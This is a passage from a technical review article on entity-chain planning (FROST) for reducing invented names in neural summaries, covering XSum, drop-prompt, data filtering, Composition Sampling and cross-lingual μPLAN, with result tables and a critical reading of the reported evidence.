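# Entity-chain planning for faithful summarization, and Mirella Lapata's part in it

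## How entity-chain planning works and who developed it

Entity-chain planning trains a summarization model to list the names, dates and numbers it will mention before it writes the summary. This list, called an entity chain, serves as a plan. A person or a program can check it against the source document and edit it, and the model then writes the summary from the edited version. The method targets a well-known fault of neural summarizers, which write fluently but invent names and figures.

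Shashi Narayan, Yao Zhao, Joshua Maynez, Gonçalo Simões, Vitaly Nikolaev and Ryan McDonald introduced the method as FROST in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021). Mirella Lapata, a professor of natural language processing at the University of Edinburgh, did not co-write that paper. She had already worked on planning in text generation for years, she helped build one of the datasets used to test FROST, and from 2022 she co-wrote the main papers that extended the method.

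### Fluent summaries with invented names

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) distinguishes extractive summarizers, which copy the important sentences out of a document, from abstractive ones, which put the content into new sentences. Abstractive summaries can be shorter and read better, but a system that writes its own sentences can also introduce false statements.

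*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a good example from summaries of a BBC article, which reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One neural system called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", and another wrote about a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Both sentences were on topic and grammatical.

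Researchers call this hallucination, meaning that a summary contains content the source document does not support. Some hallucinations add material from outside the document, like the name Nigel. Others recombine material in the document, as when a third system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentioned both Khan and the mayoralty, but Khan had never held the office.

A summary is faithful if the document supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true, whether or not it appears in the document. The Goldsmith article never gave the year of the election, so a summary that includes "2016 London mayoral election" is unfaithful on that point but factually correct. Maynez and colleagues were willing to tolerate true additions like this, but they found that over 90% of the hallucinations that introduced outside material were wrong.

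They sampled 500 articles and had three trained annotators read each summary. They counted a summary as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in it. By that test, between 73% and 79% of the summaries from four neural systems contained a hallucination. These systems are long out of date, but the figures are why people looked for a remedy.

ROUGE, the standard score of the time, poorly reflected whether a summary was faithful to its document. It measures how many words and word sequences a generated summary shares with a human-written one, so one wrong surname lowers the score very little. Maynez and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 between ROUGE and their annotators' judgments of faithfulness, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Training taught a model to give high probability to each word of the human-written summary, but did not specifically reward it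 for staying faithful to the document.

### XSum, the dataset Lapata helped to build

The human-written summaries in the same study did no better than the machine-generated ones, and 76.9% of them contained something the article did not support. This happened because of how the dataset was created.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, all then at Edinburgh, built the XSum dataset for *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). They wanted a task that a system could not solve by copying. On Daily Mail articles, copying the first few sentences gave a ROUGE-1 score (overlap in single words) of about 41. For XSum, they collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 and used each article's journalist-written introductory sentence as the summary and the rest as the document. Copying the first sentence of the document scored about 16. About 36% of the words in XSum's summaries do not appear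 in the article, compared with 17% for CNN.

The design worked as intended, but it also left some of the names in the summaries out of the source articles, because the first sentence of a news story often gives full names and places that later sentences don't repeat. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, measured how many of the named entities in human-written summaries also occur in the source. The share was about 96% for the combined CNN/DailyMail dataset but only 79% for XSum. A model trained on XSum therefore learns from summaries in which about one name in five never appears in the article. Nan and colleagues suspected that such training data caused much of the hallucination problem, and their experiments, described below, support this at least for names.

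XSum is Lapata's most direct link to the 2021 method. It is a hard test of whether models avoid inventing entities, partly because models trained on it learn to invent them.

### Planning, lost and brought back

The idea of planning a text before writing it is much older than neural networks. Narayan made this the theme of a keynote at the summarization workshop NewSum on 10 November (2021), and gave the talk again in Cambridge the following February. Narayan (2022) argued in *Learning from Past* that older text generators had a separate planning stage, which chose and ordered the information before any sentence was written. Because the text had to follow the plan, it stayed tied to the input, and a user could steer it. Neural systems wrote far better prose but lost both properties. Narayan wanted to bring planning back so that people could inspect and control what a generator was about to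 write.

Barzilay and Lapata pointed out in *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008) that most earlier attempts to build coherence into generators relied on handwritten rules that worked only in narrow domains. A plan would be useful for news articles on any subject only if a model could learn it from examples.

Lapata's group had shown that this was possible for a different kind of input. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2019), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, worked on RotoWire, a collection of basketball statistics paired with written game reports. Their network first planned which items from the table to mention and in what order, then wrote the report using the plan. The plan improved the number of relevant facts in the reports and their order. The problem was much the same as in summarization. Puduppully and Lapata, in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*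 (2021), described neural table-to-text systems as fluent but "often imprecise, prone to hallucination" and poor at choosing what to include. The 2021 summarization paper cites this line of work. Unlike a basketball table, however, a news article is not already divided into records that a system can pick from, so someone has to decide what the units of a plan should be.

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues chose entities. The choice recalls a paper by Regina Barzilay, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Lapata, which treats entities as what makes a text coherent. They represented a text as a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. Each cell records whether the entity is the subject of that sentence, its object, in another role, or absent. In their sample text about an antitrust trial, Microsoft appears in five of the six sentences, four times as subject, while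 the trial appears only in the first and last. Coherent texts tend to have a few well-filled columns like Microsoft's and many nearly empty ones, and a program can learn to rank texts by these patterns.

However, the grid analyses an existing text, whereas an entity chain comes before the text and shapes it. The 2021 paper also does not cite Barzilay and Lapata, so the grid is better described as a related idea than as a source of the method.

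### From human-written summary to training target

Training starts from pairs of a document, d, and a human-written summary, s. A program lists the named entities, dates and numbers in the summary in the order they occur. This list is the chain, c, which serves as the plan, so nobody has to write plans by hand.

In the paper's example, a summary sentence about the film *Frozen* mentions the film and then the studio, so its chain is "Frozen | Disney". The program puts the chain in front of the summary, with a marker at the start of each. The model has to learn to produce all of this as a single string.

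The model itself is a standard one. An encoder reads the document, and a decoder writes the string from left to right in small pieces, each time taking into account the document and everything it has written so far. By the time it reaches the summary, the chain is part of what it has written. In probabilities:

p(c, s | d) = p(c | d) × p(s | c, d)

The factor p(c | d) is the probability of a chain given the document, and the chain specifies what to mention and in what order. The factor p(s | c, d) is the probability of the summary given both the chain and the document. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues trained one decoder to generate the chain and then the summary in a single pass, rather than training a separate model for each. This requires no new architecture or training objective, only training data whose target strings include the chain before the summary. Training still maximizes the log-probability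 of the target string, which is now the sum log p(c | d) + log p(s | c, d).

A new document has no human-written summary to take an entity chain from, so the trained model predicts the chain. Suppose it reads a review of *Frozen* and begins the chain with "Frozen | Pixar". Pixar did not make the film, and this mistake is visible before the model writes the sentence. A person can delete "Pixar" and have the decoder continue from "Frozen" alone. The drop-prompt procedure automates this kind of edit for entities that do not appear in the document.

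### Practice on masked sentences

A model trained on entity chains only in the last stage gets limited practice with them, so the team also included them in pretraining, the long first stage on general text. They built on PEGASUS, a summarization model that Google researchers had introduced in 2019. PEGASUS pretraining removes several sentences that look important from an ordinary document and trains the model to write them back from what is left. The removed sentences stand in for a summary, so this stage needs no human-written summaries.

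*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) adds a step to pretraining. A program extracts the entities from the masked sentences and puts them in a chain in front of those sentences. The model has to generate the chain and then the sentences, so it learns to plan and write from a large body of text before it is trained on real summaries. Finetuning on a particular dataset then uses targets in the same format.

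### One chain for the whole summary

For a summary of several sentences, the model can either write a chain for each sentence just before writing that sentence, or write one chain for the entire summary before writing any of it. The researchers tried both on the CNN/DailyMail validation set, where summaries usually run to three or four sentences.

They compared the results by entity F1, which measures how much the entities in a generated summary overlap with those in the human-written one. It combines precision (the share of generated entities that are in the human summary) with recall (the share of the human summary's entities that are in the generated one). The single chain scored 53.82 and the sentence-by-sentence version 52.06, and they chose the single chain.

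A gap of less than two points on one dataset is weak evidence, and entity F1 does not measure whether the document supports a summary. Using a single chain is still sensible, because the decoder determines all the content before generating the summary, and anyone who wants to check or edit the plan can find it in one place. The choice makes no difference for XSum, whose summaries are one sentence long.

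### A plan the model can ignore

The method does not force the summary to match the chain, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote. The decoder can write a name that is not on the list or leave out one that is. The model learns to follow the chain because the two match exactly in every training example, where the program extracted the chain from the summary.

The entities in the chain also do not have to appear in the document. The training chains come from human-written summaries, so when a journalist's summary names a person whom the article does not, the chain includes that person too. A model trained on unfiltered XSum will learn to plan unsupported names as well as to write them. To address this, the researchers also tried data filtering, which keeps only the training examples whose summary entities all occur in the document.

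A chain also doesn't show how its entries relate. The sentence that wrongly called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London could have come from the chain "London | Sadiq Khan". Both entries are in the article, so checking the chain against it would not have caught the error.

### Nan and colleagues had combined entities and filtering

Nan and colleagues, a team from Amazon Web Services and Columbia University, posted a paper combining an entity list with filtered data eight weeks before Narayan, Zhao and colleagues posted their first version in April 2021. Their filter removes every sentence in a human-written summary that contains a named entity with no match in the article, and drops the whole example if no sentences remain. On XSum, the filter removed about a third of the training data.

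Nan and colleagues then trained BART, another pretrained encoder-decoder model, to write the summary's named entities, then a special marker, then the summary. They called this JAENS. In earlier controllable summarizers, a user supplied the list of entities, but here the model had to predict it. Apart from formatting details, this is the same plan-then-write training as in FROST. They applied it to the filtered data and got these results on XSum, in percent:

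| Training of BART on XSum | Entity precision | Entity F1 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 93.6 | 76.6 | 45.6 |
| Filtered data | 98.2 | 78.4 | 45.4 |
| Filtered data, entities written first | 99.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 |

Entity precision is the share of a summary's named entities that occur in the source. Filtering the training data accounts for most of the improvement. Writing the entities first added less than a point of precision and lowered ROUGE-1 by two points, which Nan and colleagues thought might be due to the more complicated output. It helped entity F1 on CNN/DailyMail more, raising it from 70.5 to 72.2. The precision figures are probably somewhat inflated, because partial matches counted ("Harvard University" was supported if the article contained "Harvard") and the test set was filtered in the same way as the training data.

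The FROST paper does not cite Nan and colleagues. The two papers appeared eight weeks apart, so the teams may well have arrived at the idea independently, but Nan and colleagues were first with entity-first summaries trained on filtered data. They left out dates and numbers, because these vary too much in form to match reliably against the source. They also did not pretrain on chains or try editing the predicted list before the model wrote the summary.

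## What the 2021 experiments showed about invented entities and control

The main experiments in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* compare PEGASUS, finetuned in the ordinary way, with FROST, which was both pretrained and finetuned on entity chains. The team used four datasets: news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, chat conversations from SAMSum, and US Congressional bills from BillSum. They removed the chains and scored only the summaries.

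### Better-chosen entities, but no fewer inventions

| Dataset | Entity F1, PEGASUS | Entity F1, FROST | ROUGE-L, PEGASUS | ROUGE-L, FROST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 49.93 | 53.22 | 40.98 | 42.01 |
| XSum | 53.48 | 55.49 | 39.40 | 39.76 |
| SAMSum | 81.17 | 83.60 | 47.83 | 47.52 |
| BillSum | 61.91 | 63.38 | 54.80 | 54.85 |

Entity F1 rose on all four datasets, by between 1.5 and 3.3 points. ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words two summaries share in the same order, hardly changed except on CNN/DailyMail, where it rose by a point. On CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, finetuning with chains produced nearly all of the entity gain. On XSum it produced about half, and the extra pretraining produced the rest.

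However, a model can raise its entity F1 on XSum by correctly guessing a name that the article lacks. To measure invented entities separately, the team used entity precision, the share of a summary's entities that occur in the article. They also split XSum's test set into an easier set of 3,500 examples, where every entity in the human-written summary occurs in the article, and a harder set of 7,800, where at least one does not.

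On the easier set, entity precision was 0.800 for PEGASUS and 0.751 for FROST. On the harder set it was 0.361 for PEGASUS and 0.357 for FROST, so nearly two thirds of the entities in either model's summaries were missing from the article. FROST still had the higher entity F1 on the harder set, 52.12 against 50.17. Planning made the model better at choosing the entities a BBC journalist would have chosen, but did not reduce the share that were missing from the article. The paper acknowledges that the objective "does not ensure faithfulness".

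### Filtering the data and editing the chain

The team used the chains to remove unsupported entities both before and after training.

Data filtering removes examples before training. It kept only the XSum examples whose summaries had no unsupported entity, which left 62,700 of the 204,000 training examples. The Amazon and Columbia team's looser filter had kept about two thirds.

Filtering also raised the entity precision of ordinary PEGASUS, which does no planning, from 0.361 to 0.501 on the harder set. About half of the entities were still unsupported, even though the model was finetuned only on summaries without any such entities. The filter did not touch the pretraining data, which may be part of the reason.

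Drop-prompt is used after training. A program deletes from the predicted chain any entity, or part of an entity, that it cannot find in the article. For FROST trained on all the data, this raised entity precision on the harder set from 0.357 to 0.746. Combining drop-prompt with filtering raised it to 0.826.

These gains look larger than they are, because drop-prompt deletes the same entities that entity precision counts as errors. If the decoder follows the chain at all, the score has to go up. I would pay more attention to the errors that remain.

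Even when the entity chains contained only entities found in the articles, about a quarter of the entities in the summaries did not appear there. The decoder most likely added them while generating the text.

### The Walsall transfer

One of the paper's examples is a BBC football story, *Luke Leahy*. Its opening sentence, which XSum uses as the summary, reports that Walsall have signed the defender Luke Leahy from Falkirk on a two-year contract. The model sees only the rest of the article, where he is just "Leahy" and joins on a free transfer.

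FROST trained on all the data predicted the chain "Walsall | Falkirk | Liam Leahy | two" and generated a summary in which Walsall had signed Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. Drop-prompt cut the chain to "Walsall | Falkirk | Leahy", and the new summary read, "Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer."

"Liam" was wrong and "two" was right, but neither appeared in the text the model received, so both were unfaithful. Drop-prompt therefore removed both. It could not detect that "two" was factual.

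The phrase "free transfer" then appeared without an entry in the chain, because it is not a name, a date or a number. In this case the article supports it. The models trained on filtered data did worse. They all wrote that Leahy had joined for an "undisclosed fee", which the article contradicts. Even the version that also used drop-prompt made this error, although its chain, "Walsall | Falkirk | Leahy", was entirely correct. Without drop-prompt, the filtered models also kept inventing first names for him, calling him Declan, Paddy and Conor.

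A deleted entity can be true, like "two". In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labeled 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. The articles supported 67.7% of the entities. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify. In the remaining 1.9%, the summary misused something from the article. One summary expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was correct and probably useful to a reader.

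About half of the unsupported entities were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found such additions almost always wrong. Their earlier study judged longer stretches of text rather than single entities, and it tested weaker models than BART. If better models make better guesses, deleting everything unsupported will remove more true information as models improve.

To separate true additions from false ones, Cao and colleagues compared the probability of an entity given only the rest of the summary with its probability given the article as well. If the article hardly raises a name's probability, the name is probably wrong. A classifier that used both probabilities and whether the entity occurs in the article judged factuality correctly 91% of the time. Treating every entity missing from the article as false, which is close to the drop-prompt rule, was right 81% of the time. This simple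 rule did almost as well as the classifier at judging whether the article supported an entity, at 92.9% against 93.1%. Drop-prompt's rule is therefore a good test of faithfulness but noticeably worse at testing factuality.

Which of these matters depends on what the summary is for, and Maynez and colleagues noted that researchers had not agreed on whether to tolerate true additions. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), human annotators label each hallucination as benign, unwanted or questionable. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human writers more often add outside material deliberately, as context, while language models more often fabricate it. A check against the source alone therefore penalizes the human writers more.

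### What the human raters found

Because drop-prompt acts so directly on entity precision, the human ratings are better evidence of whether it works. The team sampled 50 documents from each XSum test set and collected three ratings of every summary, from 1 (fully unfaithful) to 5 (fully faithful). They compared eight versions of the models, six of which appear here:

| Model and training data | Entity precision, easier set | Entity precision, harder set | Human rating, easier set | Human rating, harder set |
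|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, all data | 0.800 | 0.361 | 4.20 | 3.15 |
| FROST, all data | 0.751 | 0.357 | 4.13 | 3.31 |
| FROST, all data, drop-prompt | 0.943 | 0.746 | 4.09 | 3.53 |
| PEGASUS, filtered data | 0.887 | 0.501 | 4.39 | 3.37 |
| FROST, filtered data | 0.806 | 0.491 | 4.19 | 3.55 |
| FROST, filtered data, drop-prompt | 0.943 | 0.826 | 4.41 | 3.85 |

On the harder set, FROST with both filtering and drop-prompt scored 3.85, compared with 3.15 for PEGASUS trained on all the data. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level. The combination also scored significantly higher than PEGASUS trained on filtered data, so filtering alone does not explain the result.

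The evidence for each measure on its own is weaker. Neither drop-prompt without filtering nor filtering without drop-prompt significantly beat PEGASUS on either test set. On the easier set, no two models differed significantly. With 50 documents per set, the study could have missed modest effects.

The 2021 paper reports that drop-prompt improved the human ratings regardless of training data and test set, but its table shows one fall, from 4.13 to 4.09 on the easier set. A drop of 0.04 means little in itself. It is more striking that the raters saw no improvement even though entity precision rose from 0.751 to 0.943 in the same comparison.

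The entailment score, a classifier's estimate of whether the document supports the summary, gave a different ranking again. On the easier set, the version the raters scored highest got 0.533, below the 0.613 for PEGASUS trained on all the data. The authors concluded that entailment scores were not a reliable guide to faithfulness on those documents.

The raters also graded overall quality, meaning relevance, accuracy, conciseness and fluency. Accuracy here allowed for true background knowledge, so a summary did not lose marks just for adding a correct first name. The combination still scored higher on the harder set, at 3.46 against 2.93 for PEGASUS trained on all the data, and this difference was also significant.

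The abstract of *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* claims better results than "state-of-the-art approaches for faithfulness". The human study supports a narrower claim, since it compared eight variants of PEGASUS and FROST and no rival method designed to reduce hallucination.

### Lower overlap scores, and little to fix on CNN/DailyMail

Drop-prompt lowered ROUGE-L on the full XSum test set from 39.76 to 37.20, and entity F1 from 55.49 to 43.17. With filtering as well, ROUGE-L fell to 35.75.

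Almost all of the loss from drop-prompt came from the harder set, where ROUGE-L fell from 41.08 to 37.39. On the easier set it stayed at 36.8. This is expected because the human-written summaries in the harder set contain unsupported entities, so a faithful summary has to differ from them. Some of the loss still matters to a reader, who no longer learns how long Leahy's contract is.

The team repeated the experiment on CNN/DailyMail, using the test examples whose human-written summaries contain unsupported entities. Raters scored every version between 4.61 and 4.71 for faithfulness, with ordinary PEGASUS at 4.67 and the combination at 4.71. PEGASUS already had an entity precision of 0.942 on these articles, which left little for either method to correct. The benefit was therefore clear only on XSum.

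### Controlling what a summary mentions

A user can also edit the chain to change what the summary covers. To see how closely FROST follows a chain, the team replaced its predicted chains with "oracle" chains taken from the human-written summaries. Entity F1 rose from 55.49 to 98.59 on XSum and from 53.22 to 97.31 on CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-L on XSum also rose, from 39.76 to 52.16, but this does not make FROST a better summarizer, because an oracle chain contains part of the human-written summary.

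The near-perfect entity scores show that the model usually follows a suitable chain. The unsupported entities that remain after drop-prompt suggest that it follows the chain less reliably when an edit has removed an entity it would normally mention.

Putting the chain in the decoder made only a small difference to control. When the team instead trained PEGASUS to read the oracle chain in front of the article, the model reached an entity F1 of 97.90 on XSum and 97.43 on CNN/DailyMail, the second slightly higher than FROST's score. FROST's advantage is mainly practical, because it writes its own chain when the user does not supply one.

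He, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) built CTRLsum, an earlier system for controlling summaries, by training BART to read a set of keywords together with the document. To make the training keywords, a program selects the document sentences that best match the human-written summary and keeps the words they share with it, except duplicates and common function words. For a new document, a separate model picks the keywords, or the user types them in.

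| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L | Entity F1 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRLsum, predicted keywords | 42.50 | 51.69 | 74.46 |
| FROST, predicted chain | 42.01 | 53.22 | 65.75 |
| CTRLsum, oracle keywords | 61.02 | 71.35 | 71.76 |
| FROST, oracle chain | 59.00 | 97.31 | 63.86 |

CTRLsum scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L, and FROST scored slightly higher on entity F1. Neither oracle comparison is quite fair, because CTRLsum's oracle keywords include most of the summary words that occur in the document, which helps its ROUGE score, while FROST receives the exact list of entities used to compute entity F1. FROST's summaries were shorter and closer to the human average of 60.70 tokens.

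Junxian He and colleagues tested control more directly by requesting a summary for each entity in 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The summary mentioned the requested entity 94.8% of the time, compared with 29.0% for ordinary BART summaries. In a separate sample, annotators judged all the summaries about unimportant entities to be factually correct. The FROST paper has no equivalent test and gives only examples of what happens when a user writes a new chain.

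Its main example is a BBC article about Lord Browne, the former chief executive of BP, and the costs of North Sea oil. FROST generated the chain "Browne | BP" and, from it, a summary in which he warned that some oil companies could go out of business if costs continued to rise. Reversing the two entries changed the order of the names in the summary but not its meaning. Adding "BBC" at the front produced a mention of a BBC interview, but also the claim that the whole oil and gas industry was in danger of "going to the wall". The trade publication Energy Voice covered what appears to be the same interview and quoted Browne as predicting this only for some companies.

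Larger edits worked less well. Given only "Brent Crude", FROST wrote that the former boss of "the world's biggest oil company" expected no recovery in the oil price until the following year, a forecast that does not appear in Energy Voice's report. Given "Brent Crude | Unions", it attributed a warning about costs to "the former chief executive of the Unions", giving Browne a job that does not exist. The paper presents these as examples of summaries on different topics, and FROST did mention every entity it was given.

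Entity precision misses such an error if both entries occur in the article, as with the false claim about Sadiq Khan. In *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026) instead extract and compare who did what to whom in the article, the human-written summary and the generated one. On 400 examples from XSum and the related XL-Sum dataset, PEGASUS scored slightly above BART on an entity measure (0.616 against 0.611) but below it on their relation measure (0.696 against 0.721).

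## Two later uses of entity chains: varied summaries and summaries across languages

In the 2021 experiments, people and programs edited chains that the model had already predicted. Lapata then co-wrote two papers that kept the entity chain as the plan but used it for new purposes. In the first, randomly varying the chain produces several summaries of the same document. In the second, the chain carries names from a document in one language into a summary in another.

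### Random chains, careful sentences

An article can have several good summaries, and an editor may want to choose among them. Beam search, the usual way of generating a summary, keeps the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete one, so it produces the same summary every time. Nucleus sampling draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. Its summaries vary, but a bad draw can add words that make no sense in context. In samples about the footballers Eden Hazard and Santi Cazorla, one summary included "Santi Cazor halibut" and another "hovercraft reporters".

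Narayan, Simões and colleagues (2022) used random sampling only for the plan in *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation*. Their method draws a chain from p(c | d) by nucleus sampling, then uses beam search to find the most probable summary for that chain. It needs no new training, and they ran it on the existing FROST model.

In the Luke Leahy transfer story, one sampled chain was "Walsall | Rory Leahy | Falkirk". When the model also sampled the summary, it wrote that Walsall had signed him on a season-long loan. With beam search, the same chain gave "Walsall have signed defender Rory Leahy from Falkirk." Beam search removed the false loan but not the false first name. In the other four samples he was Liam, Wade, Todd and Greg, so much of the variety consisted of invented names.

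The team also tested a version that limits sampled chains to entities found in the article, as drop-prompt does. All five summaries then called the player just "Leahy", but they varied little. Two were identical, and another two both reported that the Falkirk defender had joined Walsall on a free transfer, differing mainly in which club they named first.

### More faithful summaries were less varied

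For the human evaluation, the team picked 50 hard XSum articles, whose human-written summaries contain unsupported entities. Raters scored faithfulness from 1 to 4. They also scored pairs of summaries of the same article from 1 (identical) to 4 (diverse), without seeing the article.

| Method, 50 hard XSum articles | Faithfulness | Diversity | Distinct summaries out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, PEGASUS | 2.00 | 3.11 | 5.0 |
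| Nucleus sampling, FROST | 2.11 | 3.08 | 5.0 |
| Composition Sampling | 2.37 | 2.73 | 4.7 |
| Composition Sampling, limited chains | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Beam search, PEGASUS | 2.52 | – | – |
| Beam search, FROST | 2.63 | – | – |
| Beam search, FROST, limited chains | 2.78 | – | – |

Among the sampling methods, summaries became less diverse as they became more faithful. Some of that diversity was worthless, because raters who could not see the article could not tell an invented name from a real difference. The study did not measure how much of the diversity was of this kind.

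The two nucleus sampling rows do not differ significantly, so writing a chain first helped little when the sentences were still sampled randomly. The other differences among these four sampling methods were significant at the 1% level. In separate experiments with BART, reported in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) also found that beam search generally gave the most faithful summaries and nucleus sampling the least faithful. On CNN/DailyMail, an automatic error score was 3.30 for beam search and 21.61 for nucleus sampling. On XSum the gap was narrower, at 63.49 against 76.20.

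Random chains still make summaries less faithful. Without the limit, Composition Sampling scored 2.37, compared with 2.63 for FROST with beam search alone. With the limit, it scored 2.75, close to the 2.78 for beam search with the same limit. The 2022 paper's claim that its varied summaries are as faithful as the best beam search summaries therefore holds only for the version with the limit.

Results were similar on EDNA, the paper's own combined score for faithfulness and diversity. On XSum, PEGASUS with nucleus sampling and unrestricted Composition Sampling both scored 0.30, while the limited version scored 0.35. On CNN/DailyMail, human raters gave the limited version 3.89 for faithfulness, compared with 3.08 for nucleus sampling. They did not rate diversity on that dataset.

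### Are chains easier to predict than summaries?

Narayan and colleagues argued that p(c | d) is much easier to learn than p(s | d), so a model can sample a chain with more confidence than a whole summary. They illustrated this with the human-written summary of the Hazard and Cazorla article. Its chain had a negative log-likelihood of 46.95, compared with 121.18 for the summary written without a chain. A lower value means that the model assigns the text a higher probability.

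These totals are not a fair comparison because every token adds to them. A short list will usually score lower than a full summary, even if its tokens are just as hard to predict.

The per-token figures are better evidence. The paper calls them perplexities, but one is 0.24 and perplexity cannot be below 1, so they are probably average negative log-likelihoods. The figure for the summary was 1.48 without a chain and 1.15 when it followed one. For the chain and summary together, it was 1.16. For the entities within the summary, it fell from 1.36 to 0.24.

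The paper gives no per-token figure for the chain alone, but the other numbers imply one:

- Dividing 121.18 by 1.48 gives a summary of about 82 tokens.
- At 1.15 per token, the summary after the chain totals about 94. Adding 46.95 for the chain gives about 141.
- Dividing 141 by 1.16 gives about 122 tokens, so the chain has about 40 of them and averages roughly 1.2 per token.

By this estimate, a token in the chain was somewhat easier to predict than one in a summary written directly (1.2 against 1.48), but the advantage is much smaller than the totals suggest.

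The combined total also rose, from 121 to about 141. The model still had to choose which entities to mention, but it did so in the chain, and the summary then mostly repeated them, which explains the very low 0.24. Planning moves these decisions into the chain more than it makes them easier. This evidence comes from one article, though, so it cannot establish the general hypothesis.

### Later tests of varied plans

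In *Diversify Question Generation with Retrieval-Augmented Style Transfer* (2023), an outside team tested Composition Sampling on question generation, where a model writes a question from a passage and an answer. Its top question scored 16.5 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the human-written question, compared with 12.98 for nucleus sampling. Its five questions were less varied, overlapping more with each other (58.99 against 50.28). The team's own method, which borrows the style of existing questions, did better on both measures, at 19.25 and 48.91. The 2022 paper had called Composition Sampling the best available method for diverse and meaningful output, but this no longer holds for question generation.

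Later work with large language models uses the same two-step idea. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, sample keywords or a short summary with high randomness, then generate the full response with lower randomness. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, have a model propose several different outlines and write one response from each. With the small model Qwen3-4B on open-ended chat questions, this raised an AI judge's diversity rating from 2.11 to 5.58 out of 10 and slightly raised its quality rating.

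Sampling the plan from the model's own probabilities can limit variety, because those probabilities often concentrate on a few options. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model list options for each decision and let an external random number generator pick one. With Claude Opus 4.8 on chat prompts, this scored 10.61 for diversity, compared with 5.73 when the model made each decision directly, which is closer to how Composition Sampling gets its chains. These tests used open-ended tasks such as chat and stories, where no source document limits what the answer may contain. In summarization, a more varied plan could contain more names that aren't in the source.

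### Names in two languages

Cross-lingual summarization takes a document in one language and produces a summary in another. The model can get a name wrong by inventing it or mistranslating it. *μPLAN* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023), which Lapata co-wrote, used the entity chain to deal with both problems. The paper appeared at the EACL conference in 2024.

They trained on XWikis, a dataset Lapata had built with Laura Perez-Beltrachini from Wikipedia in English, Czech, French and German. Each document is the body of an article in one language, and its summary is the opening paragraph of the matching article in another. To build a chain, a program collects the links in the summary and looks each up in Wikidata, a database that gives every item one identifier and a standard name in each language. A link to "Southern California" leads to the German "Südkalifornien" without machine translation.

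The chain gives each item's name in both languages, such as "dark matter & matière noire". It includes ordinary concepts as well as the people, places and organizations in FROST's chains. Huot and colleagues finetuned mT5, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, with and without chains.

| From English into | Entailment, no chain | Entailment, μPLAN | ROUGE-L, no chain | ROUGE-L, μPLAN |
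|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.54 | 56.16 | 37.57 | 39.53 |
| Czech | 33.79 | 37.70 | 32.74 | 33.18 |
| German | 38.92 | 42.98 | 38.58 | 38.94 |
| French | 40.83 | 52.72 | 41.36 | 41.57 |
| Average | 41.77 | 47.39 | 37.56 | 38.30 |

Faithfulness improved more clearly than ROUGE-L, at least as the classifier measured it. The average entailment score rose by 5.6 points, with French accounting for more than half of the rise. ROUGE-L rose by only 0.7, and about two thirds of that came from English to English.

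Human raters compared 100 pairs of summaries for each of the three foreign languages. For accuracy, they preferred μPLAN in 13.3% of cases and the model without chains in 7.0%, and called the other 79.7% a tie. The difference was statistically significant. They also preferred μPLAN more often for informativeness (20.0% to 11.7%), but the two models were about equal on coherence. The raters did not judge the systems that used machine translation.

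Those systems did better than μPLAN on entailment when the summaries were in English. The average scores were 48.88 for translating the document into English and then summarizing it, 44.71 for summarizing first and then translating, and 43.00 for μPLAN, although μPLAN had the highest ROUGE-L of the three. In the paper's text, Huot and colleagues acknowledge only that the translate-first system scored higher. They suggest that translation drops details, and that the classifier works better when document and summary are both in English. This may be part of the reason, but the translate-first system also outscored μPLAN, 63.29 to 60.71, on the English-to-English examples, which needed no translation.

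Chains also helped with language pairs that the model had not trained on. When English-to-Czech examples were left out of training, ROUGE-L was 18.64 with chains and 15.10 without them. Both scores are far below the 33.18 that μPLAN reached after training on the pair.

Newer models still make mistakes with names. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, tested four open models of up to about 20 billion parameters on 24 languages. One article mentioned the Scottish Cup semi-finals. The German summary got this right, but the Hungarian one called the match the final and the Turkish one called the competition the "Champions Cup". Ryu and colleagues did not test entity chains, but a Wikidata name might have prevented the Turkish error. It would not have prevented the Hungarian one if the chain contained only the competition's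 name.

### Choosing entities and ordering them

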